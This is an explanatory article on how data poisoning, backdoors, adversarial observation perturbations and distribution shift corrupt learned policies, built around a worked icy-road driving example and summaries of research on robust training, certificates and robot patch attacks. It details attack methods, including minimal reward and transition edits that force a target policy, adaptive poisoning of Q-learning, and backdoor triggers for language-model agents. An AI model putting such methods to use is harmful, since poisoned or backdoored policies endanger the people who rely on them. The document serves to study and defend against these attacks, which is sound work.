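# Data poisoning, backdoors and distribution shift as threats to learned policies

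## What is a learned policy, and where can it be interfered with?

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation a machine observes. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as they do for a thermostat. A learned policy is one that a machine acquires from data, rewards or demonstrations. Learned policies play board and video games, steer robots and vehicles, and choose the commands that language-model agents run on people's computers.

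Because a policy is learned in training, problems in training can become part of it. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data, rewards or environment from which a machine learns its policy. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants before deployment and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those it was trained on, and it can happen without an attacker. A further threat, test-time perturbation, changes what the trained policy observes without affecting its training.

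We need a definition of a good policy to say what each of these damages. The usual definition comes from the theory of Markov decision processes.

### A task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value.

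The value of a policy in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent would collect on average by following the policy from that state onwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

For example, a vehicle might travel on a road that is either dry or icy for the whole trip. At each step it can go slow or fast. Going slow earns a reward of 1 and carries no risk. Going fast earns 2, but each fast step may end in a ditch, with probability 0.05 on a dry road and 0.20 on ice. The vehicle still earns 2 for the step that ends in the ditch, but it earns 0 on every later step. The discount factor is 0.9.

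Always going slow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 on either surface. Going fast on dry road has value v. The vehicle earns 2 now, and with probability 0.95 it is in the same position one step later, so v = 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × v. Solving this gives v = 2/0.145, or 13.79. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 gives 2/0.28, or 7.14.

| Road | Chance of the ditch per fast step | Value of going slow | Value of going fast | Best action |
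|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.05 | 10 | 13.79 | Fast |
| Icy | 0.20 | 10 | 7.14 | Slow |

So the best policy is to drive fast when the road is dry and slowly when it is icy. Driving slowly on a dry road lowers the value by 3.79, and driving fast on ice lowers it by 2.86. The two speeds are equally good when the chance of landing in the ditch is exactly one in nine per step, about 0.11. Anything that moves the real probability, or the learner's estimate of it, across that threshold changes which speed is (or seems) best.

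The best policy also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, going slow is worth 100 and going fast on the dry road is worth 33.6, so the best policy is to go slow everywhere. "Optimal" always means optimal for a particular MDP, and a person chose some of the numbers in it.

### Why a single policy can be best in every state

If a Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions and its discount factor γ is below 1, some policy is best from every starting state at once, and that policy can be deterministic and unchanging over time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". For a driving policy in such an MDP, this means that doing best on ice doesn't require doing worse on dry road, and that the best choice in the current state need not depend on the earlier history of the trip or on the toss of a coin.

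The proof turns on one equation. If V gives the best achievable value of each state, then

V(s) = max over actions a of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ),

where r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ afterwards, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Now treat the right-hand side as a procedure for improving a guess. Start with any numbers for V, work out the right-hand side, and put the results back in. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the numbers settle on one solution whatever the starting guess. A policy that picks, in each state, an action attaining the maximum collects exactly these values. A policy that consults the past can't do better, because its next step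 can at most attain the same maximum, whatever came before.

On the icy road, with a starting guess of 0, this procedure picks "fast" for the first five rounds and "slow" from the sixth onwards. This happens because n rounds give the best result for a trip of n steps, and on a short trip there is little future income to lose by landing in a ditch. The theorem therefore relies on the endless horizon. With a deadline, the best action in a given state can depend on how many steps remain.

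This is a textbook result. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) state it in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* and remark that letting a policy use the entire history brings no improvement. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof for finite MDPs, restricted to policies that do not change over time.

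A problem can have more than one optimal policy. If the crash probability were one in nine, fast and slow would both be optimal, and so would any mixture of them.

The words "in every state" also matter. Grand-Clément calls a policy that meets this condition "uniformly optimal" and uses "optimal" for a policy that does best from a given distribution of starting states. A policy that is only optimal in this weaker sense can behave badly in any state it never reaches. Suppose every trip in the vehicle's test programme begins on dry road. Since the surface never changes during a trip, a policy that would also speed on ice averages 13.79, the same as the correct policy, and no number of further dry-road tests would tell them apart. Backdoors are possible in large part because a policy can behave badly in states that its tests never reach.

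### How machines learn policies

The theorem concerns a known MDP. A learner usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and sometimes without knowing the rewards, so it must learn from experience. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) sorts the standard problems by whether the experience comes from live interaction or a fixed dataset, and by whether the aim is to maximise reward or to imitate an expert.

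In online reinforcement learning, the machine acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy as it goes. A car trained this way learns about ice by sliding off the road, preferably in simulation. Some online methods use only data that the current policy has just gathered, while others also learn from stored experience gathered by earlier policies.

Offline reinforcement learning drops the interaction altogether. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which another policy, possibly an unknown one, collects a dataset once, and the learner doesn't interact with the task until training is over. This is most appealing where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, healthcare and driving. But the learner can't check a record against the world. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)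 points out that the classical method treats the learned policy as a final decision rule for direct deployment, so it doesn't provide for correcting errors through later experience.

Imitation learning needs no rewards. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to a record of what an expert did in each state. A vehicle that learns this way slows on ice because the expert slowed on ice, and it will also copy the expert's bad habits.

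In a task as small as the road, a learner could keep a table with one entry per state, but realistic tasks have too many states for this. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of states in backgammon at about 10^20 and describes the number in autonomous driving as usually infinite. Learners therefore use approximations, mostly neural networks, which apply what they learned from the states they saw to similar states. This makes learned policies useful, but it also means that a policy always gives some action, even in a state its training gave no evidence about.

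Language-model agents fit the same scheme, except that the true state is hidden from them. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such an agent as a policy in a partially observable MDP. The agent receives text that describes part of the state, and its action is also text, such as a command, chosen based on the whole interaction so far.

Developers train these agents in stages, each of which starts from the model that the previous stage left behind. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, describe the sequence for their largest open model:

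- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text.
- Mid-training continues on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including records of agents at work.
- Reinforcement learning then places copies of the model in environments such as a sandbox or a search engine, where a verifier scores the outcome. This yields five specialists, which the developers merge into one model.
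- Supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation of demonstrations, fills the remaining gaps.

The last two items belong to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The order of these stages varies between developers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fine-tune on demonstrations first, then train on preferences between pairs of answers, and finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. The middle stage is now a normal part of training frontier models, according to Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, although developers have published little about how they carry it out.

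Pretraining and fine-tuning are close to imitation from a fixed dataset, while the reinforcement-learning stage is closer to the online setting. The stages also differ in who can influence their data. Anyone can post text on the public web, and it may enter a pretraining corpus. Hu and colleagues note that post-training data is usually collected privately and more carefully.

### Four premises and the threats to them

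Suppose training has worked and the vehicle has learned to drive fast when the road is dry and slowly when it is icy. This is the right policy to deploy if four premises hold.

*The training data are true.* The learner took its crash probabilities from trial runs or driving logs. Someone could edit the logs so that fast driving on ice seems to end in a ditch less than once in nine steps, which is data poisoning. Even a learner that makes no mistakes of its own would then conclude that it should speed on ice. The resulting policy may well be optimal for the task the edited logs describe, but that isn't the real task.

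*The observed state is the true state.* Suppose someone interferes with the road sensor so that an icy road registers as dry. The vehicle speeds even though its policy and training are sound. Demontis and colleagues explain that the machine takes the best action for the state it perceives, which differs from the actual state. This is called test-time perturbation. It also undermines the theorem because, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes, partly observed tasks in general have no unchanging policy that is best in every state.

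*Training covers the states met in use.* The theorem applies to every state, but honest training and testing reach only some of them. An attacker can exploit the rest by planting a backdoor, such as teaching the vehicle to speed on ice whenever a certain roadside sign is in view. If the sign is missing from both the owner's data and the owner's tests, nothing will correct or reveal the behaviour.

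*The world in use is the world of training.* The tyres wear down, and the chance of the ditch on dry road climbs from 0.05 to something above 0.11. Every record was accurate when someone made it and every sensor works, but going fast on dry road is now a mistake. This is distribution shift. A well-known case is the "reality gap", the drop in performance that Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. (Robust MDPs, which ask for good performance across a whole range of transition probabilities, are one response.)

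*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The timing of an attack matters as much as its target, because a change made during training can persist after the attacker loses access.

| Threat | Who acts | When | On what | Does the effect stay in the policy? |
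|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone who can alter what the learner learns from | Before or during training | Data, rewards or training environment | Yes, and it can affect ordinary behaviour |
| Test-time perturbation | Someone who can alter what the policy observes | During use | Observations | No; the policy itself is unchanged |
| Backdoor | Someone who can reach the training data, the training code or the finished model | Planted before deployment, active when the trigger appears | The policy first, then its input | Yes, but it stays dormant without the trigger |
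| Distribution shift | Possibly nobody | Between training and use, or during use | The states that arise, or the way the world responds to actions | No; the policy stays the same while its surroundings change |

The last column matters for repair. Repairing the sensor ends a perturbation, though it doesn't undo a vehicle crash that has already happened. Cleaning the logs after training doesn't fix a policy that has already learned from them, so someone has to retrain or repair the policy itself.

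### Where the classes blur

Backdoors fit the table least well because they involve both training and use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the association and later supply the trigger. A backdoor planted through the data is also a case of poisoning, so it breaks the first premise as well as the third. The taxonomy also allows for backdoors introduced through the training code or through direct changes to a model's parameters, in which case the training data may not have been tampered with.

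The attacker doesn't always need control at test time either. Hu and colleagues study triggers made of ordinary text that can turn up naturally while an agent works, so the attacker need do nothing after training. Demontis and colleagues would call something like this "targeted poisoning", their term for making a policy misbehave in rare states that occur by themselves. They use "backdoor" when the attacker adds the trigger to the scene. The distinction helps in working out what an attacker must be able to do. It matters less to the policy's owner, because in both cases the policy looks normal until a particular signal appears, and the word "backdoor" can reasonably cover both.

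Distribution shift and attack differ in intent, which the policy cannot observe. A car may be just as likely to slide off an icy road whether the ice formed naturally or someone poured water there to cause a crash. Schott and colleagues therefore use deliberate attacks on the environment's dynamics to prepare policies for accidental change. NIST's taxonomy covers adversaries and excludes failures without an attacker, so a defender who relied on it alone would have no category for failures caused by worn tyres.

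In offline learning, the policy itself can cause distribution shift, even if the outside world stays the same. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that an action missing from the dataset can lead to states where the learner's value estimates are unreliable, and the errors then compound. The road hasn't changed, but the new policy travels to parts of it that the old records don't describe. The third and fourth premises are hard to separate in this case.

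Finally, the timing column holds only if training ends before deployment, and some policies keep learning afterward. For such a policy, a single false sensor reading distorts the next action, as any perturbation would, and then also poisons the experience the policy learns from.

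## What do perturbed inputs at test time do to a finished policy?

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reported the first test-time perturbation attacks on trained game-playing networks, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more, even though the altered and original pictures are identical when stored as ordinary 8-bit images.

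### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem as a state-adversarial MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary that controls what the policy observes. In each true state s, the adversary can show the policy any observation from a set B(s). The policy acts on that observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The adversary can make an icy road look dry but can't change the road itself, whereas an opponent acting in the same environment as the policy could.

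The set B(s) limits the adversary's power. In experiments it usually contains every observation within a small distance ε of the true one, such as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255.

Take a fixed policy π, and write π(a | o) for the probability that it takes action a on observing o. Its value against the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σ π(a | o) ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ),

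where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The equation for an optimal policy had a maximum over actions where this one has a minimum over observations. The observation o appears only in the action probabilities, because a false observation does harm only through the action it leads to. Repeatedly improving a guess solves this equation too, and for a small, known task it gives the exact worst case of any given policy.

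The adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the observations it can show the policy and its rewards are the policy's losses. An adversary can therefore do the most damage possible without memory or randomness, and an attacker can use reinforcement learning to look for such an adversary.

### Why a best policy may not exist

Choosing a good policy is harder than evaluating one. In an ordinary MDP, the action for dry road can be chosen without affecting what the vehicle does on ice. If the adversary can make either surface appear dry, the policy's response to "dry" has to work on both.

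Suppose the adversary can make each surface look like the other. If the vehicle goes fast with probability p at each step, the policy's value is (1 + p)/(0.1 + 0.045p) on dry road and (1 + p)/(0.1 + 0.18p) on ice. As p goes from 0 to 1, the value rises from 10 to 13.79 on dry road and falls from 10 to 7.14 on ice. The worst adversary therefore shows whichever observation makes fast driving least likely when the road is dry, and whichever makes it most likely when the road is icy.

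| Policy | Worst-case value on dry road | Worst-case value on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Fast if the road looks dry, slow if it looks icy | 10 | 7.14 |
| Always fast | 13.79 | 7.14 |
| Always slow | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 12.24 | 7.89 |

A policy is worth 13.79 on dry road only if it goes fast whatever it observes, and worth 10 on ice only if it goes slow whatever it observes. No policy does both, so none is best in every state. The policy that was optimal with a working sensor now does no better than any other policy in the table on either surface.

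Memory doesn't help, because if the adversary always shows "dry", the vehicle sees the same thing on both surfaces and can learn more only by driving fast and risking the ditch. There is still a best policy in the weaker sense of best on average over a known mix of trips. Always going fast is best if more than about 43% of trips begin on dry road, and always going slow is best if fewer do.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result with a task of three states and two actions, in which exactly one action in each state earns a reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary optimal policy has a value of 100 in every state. An adversary who can make any state look like any other reduces this to 0 by always inducing the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability keeps a value of 50 in every state, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what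 it observes. The best deterministic policies have values of either about 33 in every state, or 100 in two states and 0 in the third. None of them matches the random policy in all three states, whereas in an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one.

In the same task, no policy without memory is optimal. To collect 100 in the two favourable states, a policy must take the same action whatever it observes, and that action earns nothing in the third state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classic definition of optimality probably doesn't suit this setting, and they suggest looking for other definitions or for policies that use their history.

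### How much can a policy lose?

"Always fast" and "always slow" earn the same average reward whether or not the adversary falsifies the observations. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* that this holds for every policy with the same action probabilities in all states, under any noise in the observations. Such a policy usually earns less than the optimal policy when the sensor works. If half of all trips begin on dry road, the ordinary optimal policy averages 11.90 and always going fast averages 10.47. Their training method lets the owner set how much reward to give up, then looks for the most robust policy within that limit. On this road, an owner willing to give up 1.43 per trip could use a policy that ignores the road sensor.

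Most useful policies have to respond to what they observe. For these, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss in any state:

loss ≤ 2 (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R × D.

Here R is the largest absolute reward, and D is the most that an allowed false observation can change the policy's action probabilities in any state. The measure of change is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With two actions, this is the change in the probability of either one.

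The bound is very loose. In the road example, the factor in front of D is 2 × 91 × 2 = 364. The policy that relies on its sensor has D = 1, so the bound allows a loss of 364, while the true worst loss is 3.79. The bound is still useful as a guide to training because it shows that the loss must go to zero as D does.

### Training against perturbations

Zhang and colleagues turned D into a training penalty. For each training state, the algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that would change the policy's output most and penalises that change. Game-playing networks usually score each action and take the highest-scoring one. For these networks, the penalty applies when a false observation could bring another action's score close to, or above, that of the original choice.

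Finding the worst observation exactly takes too much computation when the policy is a neural network. One version of the method uses a gradient search with added noise. Another calculates an upper limit on how much the output could change for any observation in B(s). In some states, this limit also proves that no allowed observation can change the action.

The table gives average scores from their experiments. In the three Atari games, the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The other three tasks involve simulated walking or hopping robots, and their scores under attack are the lowest from five kinds of attack.

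| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the attack turned a player that won every point into one that lost every point. The penalty removed this effect. Without an attack, it slightly lowered scores in Freeway and BankHeist and raised the robots' scores. Under attack, Hopper and Walker2d still lost half or more of their reward.

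A simpler idea is to attack the policy during training and let it adapt. This went badly in the same experiments, where a Hopper policy that trained under attack half the time scored only 174 when it was not under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that perturbations compound along a trajectory, so attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave little to learn from, while weak ones teach little robustness.

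The 2020 results also depended on the attacks available at the time, since a good score under attack is evidence only about the attacks in the test. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that early defences were too weak against stronger attacks. Researchers then got better protection by alternating between training the policy and training an adversary against it. A later method made learned adversaries practical for tasks with large observations, such as Atari, by first choosing the harmful action and then calculating a perturbation that produces it.

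Another defence uses memory, which can help where successive states constrain each other. A robot can't jump across a room, so its earlier positions rule out some of the places a false reading might suggest. One such method tracks every state consistent with the history and picks the action with the best worst-case value over that set. It applies this caution both when learning the action values and when choosing actions afterwards. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the effects of the two. Caution in learning gave the smaller gain in a simple grid world, and training on adversarial data without it did about as well as standard training. This suggests that most of the protection comes from choosing actions cautiously during use, which adds computation to every decision.

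### Is the missing optimum a practical problem?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that a policy rarely has to give up ordinary performance to be robust to small perturbations of its observations. If every observation the adversary can show has the same best action as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy still takes the right action, so it is also optimal against the adversary. They show that, for small perturbations, this condition can fail only near states where two actions tie for best or where an action's value jumps. They say such states occupy almost none of the state space in complex tasks.

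That would explain why the penalty didn't reduce performance in Pong, but the argument has limits. Where the best action changes gradually from one region of states to another, the regions must meet at a boundary where actions are tied. A false observation can matter at any state near that boundary, and the policy may visit those states often even if they occupy a small volume. The road breaks the condition completely, since its two surfaces require opposite actions.

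Optimal policies are nearly immune, yet trained networks fail even when the change is invisible. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which reduces the average error in the network's action values. A network with a small average error can still have narrow spikes of large error close to almost every state. It plays well because it seldom lands on a spike, but an attacker can search for one. The researchers therefore train the network to reduce an approximation of the largest error instead of the average. In four Atari games, the resulting policies scored about the same with and without an attack.

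### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a policy's action or value can't change by more than a stated amount under any attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues could certify individual actions (all of them in Pong, 47.5% in the game RoadRunner), but they thought it impossible to certify total reward in most tasks. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) found a way to certify it by smoothing the policy.

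Smoothing means adding random noise to the observation many times and averaging the network's score for each action. The averaged scores can't change sharply when the observation changes slightly. If q₁ and q₂ are the averaged scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action stays the same for every perturbation of size up to

(σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6 this certified radius is about 0.29σ. More noise makes the scores smoother but also brings them closer together, so the best amount depends on the task. In Pong, a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the training methods in the study. At 0.03, the example gives a radius of about 0.009. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 0.01 would already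 exceed it.

CROP gives two main ways to certify a lower bound on total reward. The first runs the policy many times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to its observations and records the returns. If an attacker can change the observation by up to ε at each of H steps, the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the recorded returns. With ε equal to a tenth of σ, this is the 16th percentile for a task of 100 steps but only the 2nd for one of 400, so long tasks are hard to certify.

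The second route applies to deterministic environments. At each state, the algorithm works out which actions a perturbation of a given size could cause, follows every resulting branch, and takes the lowest total reward of any branch. It then repeats this for larger perturbations. The number of branches can grow very quickly, although pruning helps. Across nine training methods, certified robustness was much higher in Freeway than in Pong, where the second route gave useful guarantees only for small perturbations. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell during play, so the policy was easier to mislead at some moments than others.

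In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train policies specifically for certification by widening the gap between the top two action scores. They report up to twice the certified return of earlier methods, but note that the certified return still falls quickly to zero as the allowed perturbation grows, and that the noise itself reduces the reward.

Average reward may also be the wrong thing to guarantee, since a vehicle with a good average can still have some disastrous trips. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives guarantees for a measure that also penalises variable returns. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees, especially against larger perturbations, but too much caution made the guarantees worse.

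### Attacks on robots and the limits of "small"

The largest recent effects come from visible objects that disrupt vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 cm printed patch in front of a real robot arm reduced OpenVLA-7B's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports average drops in success of 31.2% to 39.9% from a single textured sphere 3 cm across.

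*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate against OpenVLA in simulation when the attacker has full access to the model. Without that access, the rate was 86.0% with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. By the same measure, the rate was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the adversarial patches still account for most of the failures. A real robot arm took the attacker's chosen action when the patch was in view and resumed its task when the patch was removed.

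Recovery may not always be so easy, since the arm may have dropped or moved something in the meantime. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) notes that most tests leave the perturbation in place for the whole episode. It instead measures how a robot's recovery depends on how late the intervention comes, and compares adversarial patches with ordinary obstructions.

A printed patch changes a limited part of the image by a large amount. The patched image lies far outside a set B(s) that allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255, so a certificate for that set gives no protection against the patch. A state-adversarial MDP can use any B(s), but the penalties and certificates work best when the set is small. A backdoor trigger can also be a conspicuous object.

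The analysis also assumes that training was not tampered with. The bound on lost value compares the same policy with and without false observations, so a certified action can still be a bad one. If the vehicle has learned from edited driving logs to go fast on every surface, no false sensor reading can change what it does, and its certified radius is unlimited even though it drives too fast on ice.

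## How does poisoned training data produce the wrong policy?

A learner that trains on edited driving logs in effect solves a poisoned MDP, the altered task that the logs describe. This is still an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy, but that policy is optimal for the wrong task. It goes wrong in normal operation, without a trigger.

Suppose a competitor wants the vehicle to drive slowly on dry road, which would lower its value there from 13.79 to 10. The competitor could edit the rewards in the log. If the logged reward for going fast is r, then one fast step followed by slow driving appears to be worth r + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10, or r + 8.55. Driving slowly from the start is worth 10, so it looks better once the competitor lowers r from 2 to below 1.45.

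The competitor can also edit the outcomes instead of the rewards. Slow looks best once more than one in nine fast steps appears to end in the ditch. If the log holds 1,000 fast steps on dry road and 50 of them ended in the ditch, the competitor must relabel 62 safe steps as falls to raise the count to 112. Adding invented falls instead would take 69 new records, and deleting safe steps would take 551 deletions.

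The vehicle's owner may never notice the error. The competitor did not touch the records of slow driving, so the learner correctly predicts that slow driving is worth 10, and the vehicle collects 10 when it drives slowly. The learner is wrong about fast driving, which the vehicle no longer tries.

### The smallest change that forces a target policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, gave the standard formulation for recorded data. The attacker picks a target policy π† and looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes a learner adopt it:

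minimise ‖r′ − r‖ subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

Here r and r′ are the lists of original and altered rewards, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy, calculated from the altered records. The margin ε ensures that no other policy ties with the target. The attacker also chooses how to measure the size of the change. Using the sum of all changes tends to concentrate the attack on a few records, while using the largest single change spreads small changes across many records.

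For a task with finitely many states and actions, this is a convex problem, so standard software finds the best attack. A solution always exists if rewards can take any value. The proof works backwards from action values to rewards. The attacker chooses any table of action values in which the target action has the highest value in every state, such as ε for target actions and 0 for the rest, then calculates the rewards that would produce it. In this example, the rewards are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others.

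Ma and colleagues also bound how much an attacker must change the rewards. Measured by the largest single change, the amount lies between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ, where Δ is the largest gap in value between the best action and the target action in any state, plus the margin. On dry road, going slow for one step and fast afterwards is worth 13.41, which is 0.38 less than always going fast. With a tiny margin, the bounds are therefore 0.02 and 0.36. An attacker who both raises the reward for slow driving and lowers the reward for fast driving needs to change each by about 0.23.

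In one experiment, a simulated vehicle learned to drive to a given point from 400 recorded steps. The attacker changed the recorded rewards so that the vehicle learned to drive to a different point, and the learned policy exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. The changes had a size of 0.73, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. In a grid world, the attacker diverted an agent from the nearer of two goals to the farther one with changes of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The attacker in these experiments had the complete dataset and knew how the learner would estimate the task from it.

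Imitation learners are easier to poison. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the German research institute MPI-SWS, points out that an attacker can simply replace the actions in the demonstrations with the target actions, and behaviour cloning will copy them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that attackers can also tamper with the recorded human preferences used to train language models.

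### Why transitions matter as well as rewards

In the equation for an optimal policy, the reward covers one step, while the next state determines all future value. A false fall into the ditch removes 9 units of apparent future value, but a false reward can remove at most 2 if rewards must stay between 0 and 2. The competitor would have to set the reward to 0 in 276 fast records to match the effect of 62 false falls. Without the limit on rewards, a single record with a reward of about −550 would be enough, but it would be easy to notice.

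Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extended the formulation to transitions in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They note that transitions are the more natural target in some applications, such as stock management, where market supply and demand determine the next state. Their agents maximise average reward per step instead of discounted reward, but the attacker still looks for the smallest change to the MDP that makes the target policy outperform all others by a margin.

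Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, to check that the target policy beats all others, the attacker only has to compare it with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions in each, that is 100 policies out of 2^100.

Changing transitions does not always work. If every state and action earned the same reward, no change to the transitions could make one policy better than another. The attack needs a worse state to send the agent to, so the construction in the paper redirects non-target actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy, which is the ditch in the road example. In a test with four states, reward attacks succeeded at every margin up to 1, whereas transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer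 version of the work, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together.

### Poisoning a live environment

An online learner collects its own data, so the attacker has to alter the feedback as it arrives. The simplest method is to give the feedback that the poisoned MDP would give for each action. Any competent learner then moves towards the target policy, because every action outside that policy is inferior in the poisoned MDP. The usual measure of competence is regret, the total reward a learner has lost so far compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the learner must be choosing inferior actions less and less often.

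This changes which attack requires the least manipulation. Against recorded data, the competitor could move both driving rewards by 0.23 instead of moving the fast reward alone by 0.55. Against a live learner, the competitor would have to add the bonus for slow driving at every slow step throughout training. An attacker who changes only the fast reward intervenes only when the vehicle goes fast, which soon becomes rare. In simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues, the total manipulation grew in proportion to time for attacks that altered target actions, while the average manipulation per step shrank towards zero for attacks that left them alone. The attacker knew the task but not the learner's algorithm.

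The attacker can also change the learner's actions. For example, when the vehicle chooses to go fast, the attacker makes it do something else, and the learner attributes the bad result to going fast. The method MPI-SWS describes substitutes the worst available action whenever the learner departs from the target policy. It fails if the target action is the worst one in some state, and *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restricts its guarantees to certain target policies.

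### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

Feedback from a fixed poisoned MDP can take a very long time to work, because the learner has to reach every relevant state through its own exploration. An attacker who can see the learner's current estimates can speed this up. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of attack on Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action values and updates one entry after each step. The attacker reads the table at every step and can change each reward by up to a fixed amount.

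The adaptive attack handles one state at a time, starting with the target state farthest from where the agent begins. It rewards the agent for travelling there, then adjusts the rewards until the target action has the highest estimated value, and moves on to a nearer state without undoing the earlier work. In grid-like tasks, the number of steps grows polynomially with the number of states if only a few states matter to the attacker and the cap is large enough. It can grow exponentially for an attack that ignores the learner's progress.

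The test task was a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted the agent to keep walking into the wall when it was at the left-hand end. Over 100,000 steps, the fixed attack left the learner off target for about 9,430 steps and the adaptive attack for about 30. The comparison isn't quite even, since the fixed attack had a cap of 0.2 and the adaptive one a cap of 1. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Adaptive attacks may also be easier to detect because the rewards keep changing, according to MPI-SWS.

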